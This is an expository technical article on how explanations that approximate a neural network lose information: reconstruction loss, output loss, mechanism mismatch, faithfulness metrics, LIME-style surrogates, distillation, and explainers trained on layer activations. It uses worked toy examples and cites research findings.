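# Information loss in explanations that approximate a neural network, and models built to be their own explanation

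## What an explanation can lose when it approximates a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a series of numerical steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set during training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. The last layer produces the output. In an image classifier, the output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In a language model, it is one score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

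Nobody writes a neural network's intermediate steps by hand. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes deep learning as the automatic learning of a hierarchy of feature extractors. This is the source of the difficulty, because training produces the features but no labels for them, so a person who opens the network finds long lists of numbers.

Explanation methods try to replace those numbers with something readable, either after training or as part of the model's design. To produce a post-hoc explanation, a researcher leaves the trained network unchanged, fits a simpler object to its outputs or activations, and reads that object instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes this as building a second model to explain the first. An explanation by construction comes from a model whose designers built the readable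 parts into the calculation, so that every prediction has to pass through them. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate "red beak" and "webbed feet", then compute the species from those estimates alone. Rudin argues that such models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write that these models often underperform ordinary networks, but Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must trade off.

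With a post-hoc explanation there are two objects, the network and its stand-in, and so there is room for a gap between them.

### Three kinds of loss

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits the network at a chosen layer. Here $h$ is the activation at the split and $g$ is all the computation after it, so the output is $g(h)$. A method that explains the activation describes $h$ in simpler terms, such as amounts of a few concepts, and then reconstructs an approximate activation $\hat h$ from that description.

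Reconstruction loss is the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Output loss is the change in the network's predictions when the explanation replaces the real computation, which here is the difference between $g(h)$ and $g(\hat h)$. For a classifier, it is also called classification loss. Mechanism mismatch occurs when the explanation gives the right output by steps that the network does not use.

A small reconstruction loss does not guarantee a small output loss. For example, suppose the activation is $h = (10, 1)$ and the rest of the network computes the score $2h_2 - 1$, where $h_2$ is the second entry of $h$. The score is 1, which is above zero, so the network assigns the positive class.

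Now suppose an explanation rebuilds the activation as $(10, 0)$. The squared error is 1, about 1% of the original's squared length, $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$. But the score drops to −1 and the class flips. Suppose instead that the explanation rebuilds the activation as $(5, 1)$. The squared error is 25, about 25% of the squared length, but the score is still exactly 1. The harmless reconstruction has twenty-five times the squared error of the one that flips the class, because squared error weights all directions equally, while the rest of the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

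Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a more careful version of this, also in two dimensions. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and use equally sparse descriptions, while each preserves a quantity that the other damages. (The quantities there are ones that a newly fitted linear model can read off the activations, which is not quite the same as what the network's own later layers compute from them.)

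The two losses are related, however. Kůr and colleagues show that the output error is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch a distance. In the toy example the constant is 2. The reconstruction $(10, 0)$ lies at distance 1 from the original and changes the score by 2, the most the bound allows. The reconstruction $(5, 1)$ lies at distance 5, so the bound allows a change of 10, but the score does not change. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, they found output errors of about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the remaining computation. The bound therefore holds but is loose, and when many layers remain, the provable constant can be much too large.

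The same example can also show mechanism mismatch. Suppose that in every image tested, the first entry happens to be ten times the second. A rule that computes 0.2 times the first entry minus 1 then matches the network's score every time, including the score of 1 for $(10, 1)$, so the output loss on those images is zero. But the rule depends entirely on the first entry, to which the network gives no weight. On an unusual image with activation $(10, 0)$, the rule gives 1 and the network gives −1.

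Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program used in the American justice system to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with those two variables. A model can reproduce most of another model's predictions from different inputs, so its inputs are weak evidence of what the other model uses.

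Even a model that replaces only a single layer of a network can fit the layer's outputs well while using the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a transcoder, a small network that takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output using few active units. The layer returned the absolute value of each number in its input. Olah made one particular input, three ones followed by zeros, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that responds to that input and produces the whole answer. The answer is correct, but the original layer has no such memorised case. The training objective penalises active units, so it favoured this shortcut, which uses one unit instead of three. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and it concerns a toy model.

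### Measuring the loss

Five formulas recur in this literature. The simplest is the squared error of a single reconstruction, summed over the entries of the activation:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=\sum_j (h_j-\hat h_j)^2$$

The amount of information lost does not indicate whether that information affects the output, so Kumar and Ahuja treat it only as a proxy for faithfulness.

Raw squared error also depends on how large the activations happen to be. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes that dependence by dividing by the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$, with $\mathbb E$ denoting an average over many inputs:

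$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

*Mind the Tail* (2026) explains that a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement on always predicting the mean activation. (The 1% and 25% in the toy example are not FVUs, since they compare an error with the length of one activation.) FVU misses error in low-variance directions when a few other directions hold most of the variance.

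This omission can be very large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance at the layer they examined. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance there but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If one direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained fraction of the total. For Qwen that factor was roughly 890.

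The remaining formulas compare outputs. Top-1 agreement is the share of $n$ inputs on which the network and its surrogate (the simpler model that turns the explanation back into a prediction) choose the same class. Write $p_i$ for the network's probabilities on input $i$ and $q_i$ for the surrogate's, with $\mathbf 1$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_j p_{ij}=\arg\max_j q_{ij}\big]$$

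Agreement compares only the top choices, so it misses everything below them. Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 kinds of object, kept the directions its last layer uses, and replaced the importance attached to each with a random number. The altered network still agreed with the original 97.5% of the time, but the average distance between their probabilities was 0.862, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

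Agreement also has to be compared with a baseline. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied small networks trained to imitate larger ones. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, they point out that two classifiers with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained to copy the other, because both are right on at least that many. For such a pair, 70% agreement would be no evidence that one explains the other.

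The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in all the classes. For one input it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

and researchers average it over inputs. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities coincide. What it misses is an absolute scale: it has no upper limit, and Kumar and Ahuja object that a given value allows a comparison between two explanations but hardly a verdict on one. In the toy example, if the usual logistic formula converts scores to probabilities, the network gives the positive class 73% and the reconstruction $(10, 0)$ gives it 27%. The KL divergence is 0.46. A reader who saw only that number would not easily guess that the decision had reversed.

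The rise in cross-entropy, finally, brings in the true answer. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, or in a language model to the token that really comes next. With $y_i$ for the correct answer on input $i$, the rise is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\log p_i(y_i)-\log q_i(y_i)\big]$$

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, subtract the original model's cross-entropy in this way because that model makes errors too, and a perfect reconstruction would reproduce them. Delisle and Tan use the term "splice cost" for the rise in cross-entropy when SAE reconstructions replace a language model's activations.

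The formula misses every change that leaves the probability of the correct answer the same. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the original and altered models assign the same probability to the correct token but the tokens they rank highest all differ, and cross-entropy does not rise. Gains and losses can also cancel in the average. In the toy example, the reconstruction $(10, 0)$ raises cross-entropy by exactly 1 if the positive class is correct and lowers it by the same amount if it is not, so over an even mixture of such cases the average change would be zero although every decision had flipped.

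In machine learning, a "loss" is ordinarily a training objective, a number that an algorithm minimizes, and it need not measure missing information. One common SAE objective, which Gao and colleagues use as a baseline, is squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients in the description. Because of the penalty, an SAE that rebuilt every activation exactly would still have a positive training loss. A language model's own cross-entropy is also positive before anyone tries to explain the model. Calling an explanation "lossless" is therefore a claim about what one can recover from it, not about whether a training objective has reached zero.

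### Faithfulness and lossless explanations

Most of the output measures are versions of one definition. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, $e(x)$ the explanation, $s$ the surrogate that turns the explanation into a prediction, and $d$ some measure of distance. The unfaithfulness of the explanation is the expected distance between the two outputs:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[d\big(f(x),\,s(e(x))\big)\big]$$

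Kumar and Ahuja write this as an integral over all inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) states it for probabilities, uses squared difference as the distance, and specifies the distribution $\mu$ of the test inputs. The choice of $\mu$ matters because a surrogate may agree with the network only on inputs close to the one it was meant to explain. Kumar and Ahuja want $s$ to be as simple as possible because it stands for the mental arithmetic a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. An elaborate surrogate can score well even when that person has no idea how to do this.

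This kind of comparison is common, and the systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 works under it. Kumar and Ahuja introduce faithfulness as a match with the model's internal computation, but the formula above compares only outputs. The rule based on the wrong entry of the activation would therefore have scored perfectly on the images where the two entries move together.

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still be wrong about the world. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports regression experiments in which some surrogates closely tracked a network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. These surrogates had copied the network's general behaviour but missed the part that made it better than simpler models.

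An explanation is lossless if the model's output can be recomputed from it exactly, $s(e(x))=f(x)$, for every input it covers. How strong this condition is depends largely on the coverage, which may be a single image, a region of similar inputs or everything the network accepts. Reconstructing the activation exactly is sufficient, as Kůr and colleagues note, because if $\hat h=h$, the remaining computation receives the same numbers and returns the same output. Exact reconstruction is not necessary, however, since an explanation that always halved the first entry in the toy example would still produce the correct score every time, even though all its activations would be wrong.

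The definition also does not specify the mechanism. An explanation by construction is lossless because its parts are the parts the model computes with, so it does specify the mechanism.

The network itself satisfies the definition trivially. Kumar and Ahuja use this fact to test their own measure, giving it the last layer's actual weights as a "perfect" explanation and checking that the error is zero. Rudin concludes more harshly that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. This is too strong if only outputs count, since two different calculations can give the same output for every input, but it does identify the real difficulty, which is that an explanation can easily be exact while explaining nothing. Gao and colleagues describe an SAE that would do this. With an infinitely large dictionary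 containing an entry for every point of the activation space, it could reconstruct any activation perfectly from a single entry, yet it would have no structure at all.

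## Simpler models fitted to a network's outputs

One way to explain a network without looking inside it is to collect its outputs on many inputs and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to them. A local surrogate approximates the network only near one chosen input, while a global surrogate is meant to approximate it everywhere. Neither reconstructs the network's activations, so neither has reconstruction loss, but both can still have output loss and mechanism mismatch.

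### Fitting a linear model around one input

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A user picks an input and divides it into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. The program makes many copies of the input, each with random parts removed, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which parts remain. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps it short.

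Copies that resemble the original count for more. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the linear model, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy keeps. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

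Fitting a linear model to a network's outputs can lose information even for a two-word review. Suppose a network gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.3 and an empty text 0.5. If all four texts count equally, the best linear fit starts at 0.65, subtracts 0.5 when "not" is present and adds 0.1 when "good" is present. Its prediction is off by 0.15 for each text. It also gives "good" a small positive weight, although deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the network's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The linear model gives each word a fixed weight, so it cannot represent how the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

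Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a network is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They also pointed out that the choice of parts used in an explanation can rule out the correct one. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why.

### Eight methods as one procedure

Several other methods do not look like model fitting at all. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each input number changes. But Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all solve the same kind of problem:

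$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the input to explain and $\xi$ is random noise that turns it into a neighbour. The distribution $\mathcal Z$ of that noise defines the neighbourhood, $\mathcal G$ is the class of simple models, and $\ell$ is the loss. All eight methods use linear models for $\mathcal G$, so they differ only in neighbourhood and loss. The loss compares either outputs (squared error) or slopes (gradient matching).

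| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | Add Gaussian noise whose width shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the range shrinking towards 1 | Gradient matching |
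| LIME | Switch features off at random, favouring copies close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Switch features off at random, with weights that yield Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | Squared error on the change in output |

With gradient matching, a linear model with weights $w$ has loss $\mathbb E\lVert\nabla f(x_0+\xi)-w\rVert^2$. The mean of a collection of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies of $x_0$. SmoothGrad computes this average. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the gradient at $x_0$, which is what Vanilla Gradients computes.

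The framework also explains why methods disagree about the same prediction even when each is calculated correctly. In the review example, Occlusion removes "good" from the full text and gives it a score of −0.2, while the linear fit over all four texts gives it +0.1.

Because the average of slopes is the slope of the average, SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. For example, the ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$ that many networks apply at each layer, has a slope of 1 at 0.1. With noise of standard deviation 1, SmoothGrad averages slopes of 0 and 1 there and returns about 0.54. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference between an explanation of the blurred surrogate and one of the original network the "explanation gap", and measure it by how much fine detail the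 smoothing removes. They argue that the grain in the plain gradients of image classifiers, which people often treat as noise, reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail. A network made of ReLUs is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, so the plain gradient is correct there even when it looks grainy.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If each method fits a different neighbourhood, one might hope to find a single explanation that works in all of them. Han and colleagues prove that there is none unless the network is itself simple. They define the distance between the network and the class of simple models as

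$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

which is the worst error, over all inputs $\mathcal X$, of the simple model whose worst error is smallest. The theorem states that however well an explanation $g^*$ fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

To prove it, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input on which $g^*$ has its largest error, and let the second neighbourhood be the line segment from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The largest error of $g^*$ on that segment is then its largest error anywhere. Since $g^*$ is in $\mathcal G$, that error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the smallest worst-case error of any model in $\mathcal G$.

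For example, let $f(x)=x^2$, explain it at $x=1$ with a straight line, and use the absolute difference as the loss. The tangent there is $2x-1$, and its error is $(x-1)^2$, which is 0.01 at $x=1.1$ and 4 at $x=3$. If the inputs run from −1 to 3, the line with the smallest maximum error is $2x+1$. Its maximum error is 2, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=2$. The tangent's maximum error of 4 is above that, as the theorem requires. But $2x+1$ has an error of 2, its maximum, at $x=1$, the point being explained.

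The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. It is a worst-case result, so the second neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody will ever give the network. In practice, the theorem means that asking for the best explanation makes sense only for a specified neighbourhood.

When the network already belongs to $\mathcal G$, the distance $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is zero, and the theorem implies only that some error is at least zero. If $f$ were $3x+2$, a line fitted perfectly around any point would equal $f$ everywhere. Han and colleagues use this special case as a test called model recovery, which requires an explanation method to return the model being explained if that model is linear.

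Only some of the methods recover the weights of a linear model. For $f(x)=3x_1+2x_2$ at the input $(2,5)$, methods that add continuous noise return the weights, $(3,2)$. Methods that multiply the input or switch features off return the weights times the input, $(6,10)$, which reverses the ranking of the features. These products are a sensible measure of how much each feature contributed to the total of 16, but they are wrong as a copy of the model.

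Han and colleagues checked this with a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of countries' health, economy and population. They explained 100 test cases with seven of the methods (all but C-LIME), using 1,000 perturbations where a method needed them. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the regression's weights, while the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the input. They found a similar result for a logistic regression on 24 features of home-loan applications.

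They then explained neural networks, altered the features that each method ranked as unimportant, and measured how far the prediction moved. The five methods that multiply or switch off features did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise. Which methods do best therefore depends largely on the choice of test. The networks were also easy to explain, or at least gained little from being nonlinear. On the loan data they were 75% accurate, compared with 74% for logistic regression.

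### How closely local surrogates fit

Linear surrogates can fit poorly even near the input they explain when networks are harder to approximate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs around an input that the surrogate reproduces. For LIME with a linear model, average $R^2$ ranged from 0.243 on images of handwritten digits to 0.886 on diabetes records, and it was below 0.4 on four of the eight datasets.

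Users cannot tell this from the explanation itself. On California house prices, the linear surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation. Repeated runs still gave almost identical explanations, with an average similarity of 0.999 out of 1, because a rigid model can give the same poor answer every time.

More flexible surrogates usually fit better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used a decision tree with softened splits, tuned like a small neural network, and raised $R^2$ on the house prices to 0.960. The tree beat the linear model on seven datasets, but on another set of house prices, from Ames, Iowa, it reached 0.713 compared with the linear model's 0.865. It also gave less stable explanations on most datasets, and a reader has to follow a tree of gradual splits instead of a short list of weights.

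An average over a neighbourhood can hide large errors close to the input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports a test on 50 points where a small network gave two classes almost equal probabilities. The test sampled inputs from a Gaussian distribution around each point and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the point. Only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, so they barely affected the average. LIME weights samples by distance to counter this problem, but someone has to choose the width of the weighting.

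The sampling can also produce impossible inputs. In a second test, on census records, adding Gaussian noise to five features gave impossible values in about 73% of the samples, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Both are zero for many people, and noise makes a zero negative half the time. A surrogate fitted to such samples partly describes the model's outputs on impossible records.

A third test used 250 predictions of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on the same kind of records. In 90% of cases, LIME's own sampling gave a different top-ranked feature than a sample of real nearby records did. It also fitted worse, with a squared error of 0.017 against 0.006. Shuffling feature values among the nearby records changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases but left the error almost unchanged. A fresh random draw of the same records changed the top feature in 8% of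 cases. Output error therefore cannot be used to choose between surrogates that match the outputs equally well but rank different features first.

### Imitating the whole network

A global surrogate is a single model that stands in for the network on all inputs. To build one, a researcher trains a decision tree, a list of rules or a smaller network on the original network's outputs instead of the true answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the idea back to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks. It also describes surrogates that must match the original exactly. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to compile a random forest into one decision tree that gives the same output for every input. They also proved that checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method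 is fast in every case.

Most global surrogates are approximate. Eshbaugh found some to be faithful but inaccurate, including a linear surrogate of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. It reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the linear model fitted directly to the costs. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian districts with mid-range incomes. The surrogate's $R^2$ was about 0.65 in those districts and fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth, which the training data had excluded. It stayed at about 0.65 in the richest tenth, but there the surrogate predicted house prices better than the network did.

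Research on distillation, the training of a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" network's probabilities, shows that the surrogate's simplicity is not the only cause of such gaps. Stanton and colleagues often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. In the no-free-lunch theorem's terms, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ was zero.

With a small network for handwritten digits, the student matched the teacher's top choice on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a deeper network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best student reached 86% agreement. Students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well.

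Stanton and colleagues traced most of the problem to optimisation. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 83.3% of the images used to train it, even after 5,000 passes through the data. They then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still produced a poor copy when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. The shared architecture made a lossless copy possible in every case, but ordinary training found it only when the student started close to the teacher's weights.

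These 2021 results come from networks that are small by today's standards, but later studies reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied language models and found no statistically significant correlation between how closely students matched their teachers and how well they performed. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence that a distilled model copies its teacher.

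### Proxies that fail on new kinds of input

Researchers can also simplify part of a network directly and run the simplified version in place of the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this with small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained the networks to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To find the matching opening bracket, the networks compare vectors for different positions in the sequence. The researchers compressed these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

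With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. Even with eight directions, the simplified network failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

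Friedman and colleagues suggest that the compression keeps coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses finer, low-variance ones that matter only on harder inputs. When they instead simplified the network by making it attend only to the single best-matching position, it did slightly better than the original on deep nesting, so it would have led an observer to overestimate the original network rather than underestimate it.

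The gap also appeared in larger Transformers trained on Java code when they were tested on other programming languages, but not when they were tested on more deeply nested Java. It was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that seemed to copy these names cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in unfamiliar languages.

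### Adequate for a stated purpose

Surrogates can still be useful. Han and colleagues describe an explanation as a simplification that is accurate enough to be useful, and they allow that two explanations fitted to different neighbourhoods can disagree while each is accurate in its own. Similarly, the tangent to $x^2$ is useful even though it fails at 3, provided that it comes with a statement of where it applies.

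Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where a surrogate was good enough to expose a flaw in a classifier. The classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A surrogate can reveal this reliance on an accident of the data without matching the classifier everywhere, and anyone can check the finding by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

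The defence depends on stating the neighbourhood and measuring the fit there. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* adds that the right test inputs depend on the question, since explaining how a model treats plausible people requires plausible records, while studying robustness may require strange ones.

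The simpler model's fit also has to be measured on the kind of claim it is used to support. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether an open language model can explain a closed one that outsiders can only query. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation between how strongly each favoured "yes" was 0.718. When they compared how much deleting each sentence changed the models' answers, the median fell to 0.451, and for single words it was 0.168.

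Part of that drop comes from shared accuracy, which inflates the first figure as it does top-1 agreement. Among questions with the same correct answer, the two sentence-level measures were much closer (0.498 and 0.428 for "yes", 0.407 and 0.429 for "no"). The first figure would still be weak evidence of which words a closed model relies on.

Chlenski and colleagues also found that the substitution works fairly well when a single piece of text strongly supports the answer. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where that support was strongest, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, against 63% for a simple count of shared words. In the remaining cases it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to tell the two groups apart.

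## Training an explainer to reconstruct activations or to preserve the classification

Surrogates fitted to a network's outputs do not use its activations. Researchers can instead attach a second network, called an explainer, to one of the layers. The explainer turns the layer's activation into something more readable, such as a few features or an image. What it keeps depends on whether it is trained to rebuild the activation, by minimising reconstruction loss, or to preserve the class, by minimising classification loss.

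### Why the objectives diverge

Let $h$ be the activation and $e=\hat h-h$ the explainer's error. Reconstruction loss is the squared length of $e$. For the output, let $p$ be the network's probabilities at $h$ and $q$ its probabilities at $h+e$, and expand $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ in powers of $e$. The constant term is zero because a distribution does not diverge from itself. The first-order term also vanishes, as *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) explains, because the slope of the divergence with respect to the class scores is $q-p$, which is zero when $e$ is zero. The quadratic term is the first that remains:

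$$\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top F e,\qquad F=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each class score changes with each entry of the activation. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output distribution is to changes in the activation along each direction. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for the layers of a language model, and it also applies to a classifier. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the divergence but not its quadratic term (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026).

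With two classes, the matrix becomes $F=p(1-p)\,gg^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of one class and $g$ is the gradient of its score. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives this form for a small network. The output loss is then about $\tfrac12p(1-p)(g\cdot e)^2$, so only the part of the error along $g$ counts. For the toy activation $(10,1)$, this gives 0 for the harmless reconstruction and 0.39 for the one that flips the class. The exact loss for the second is 0.46, which differs from the approximation because the error is not small.

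The probabilities of $K$ classes add up to 1, so $F$ has at most $K-1$ independent directions. In a ten-class classifier with 4,096 numbers in a layer, at most nine directions affect the output to this order around any given input. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Training an explainer only on outputs therefore does little to make it preserve anything when the network is confident.

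The choice of objective matters most when the explainer cannot keep all the information in an activation. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) argues this for linear models. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1, the network uses only the second, and the explainer can keep one number. An explainer trained on reconstruction keeps the first entry, which leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained but loses everything that determines the class. If it is trained to match the network's output instead, it keeps the second entry and preserves every prediction, but leaves 99% of the variance unexplained.

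Zaher and colleagues describe the same mismatch in sparse autoencoders. These are usually trained to minimise squared error, although some researchers now train them on the model's output distribution. Zaher and colleagues do not compute $F$ in their experiments.

A classification loss can also use either the network's own probabilities or the correct labels as its target. With a correct label $y$, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p-y$ at $e=0$, which is zero only if the network is certain of the right answer. Otherwise, the explainer can lower its loss by moving away from the real activation in a direction that corrects the network. It can't lower its loss this way when the target is the network's own probabilities.

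### Rebuilding a classifier's features

In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attached explainers to networks that recognise animals in photographs. The explainer takes a middle layer's feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the image each filter responds, and passes them along two tracks. In the interpretable track, a penalty pushes each filter to respond to a single part of one kind of animal, such as a bird's head. The ordinary track carries textures and other information that these part filters don't capture. A decoder then uses a weighted mixture of the two tracks to rebuild the activations of two later layers.

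The ordinary track helps reconstruct the activations but explains nothing, so its share of the signal is left unexplained. The training objective rewards keeping that share small. In explainers for VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, the interpretable track supplied about 80% to 96% of the signal. For AlexNet, an older classifier, it supplied only 58% on bird photographs.

Zhang and colleagues fed the rebuilt activations back into the classifier and counted its errors. They also trained a version of each explainer with the ordinary classification loss instead of the reconstruction loss. The table gives error rates for distinguishing six kinds of animal and for distinguishing birds from other images.

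| Task and network | Original network | Explainer trained on reconstruction | Explainer trained on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six animals, VGG-M | 6.12% | 6.62% | 5.22% |
| Six animals, VGG-S | 5.95% | 6.97% | 5.43% |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 2.03% | 2.17% | 2.49% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 4.41% | 10.98% | 3.57% |
| Birds, VGG-M | 2.66% | 6.84% | 2.54% |
| Birds, VGG-S | 2.76% | 8.53% | 2.72% |
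| Birds, VGG-16 | 1.09% | 6.04% | 0.90% |

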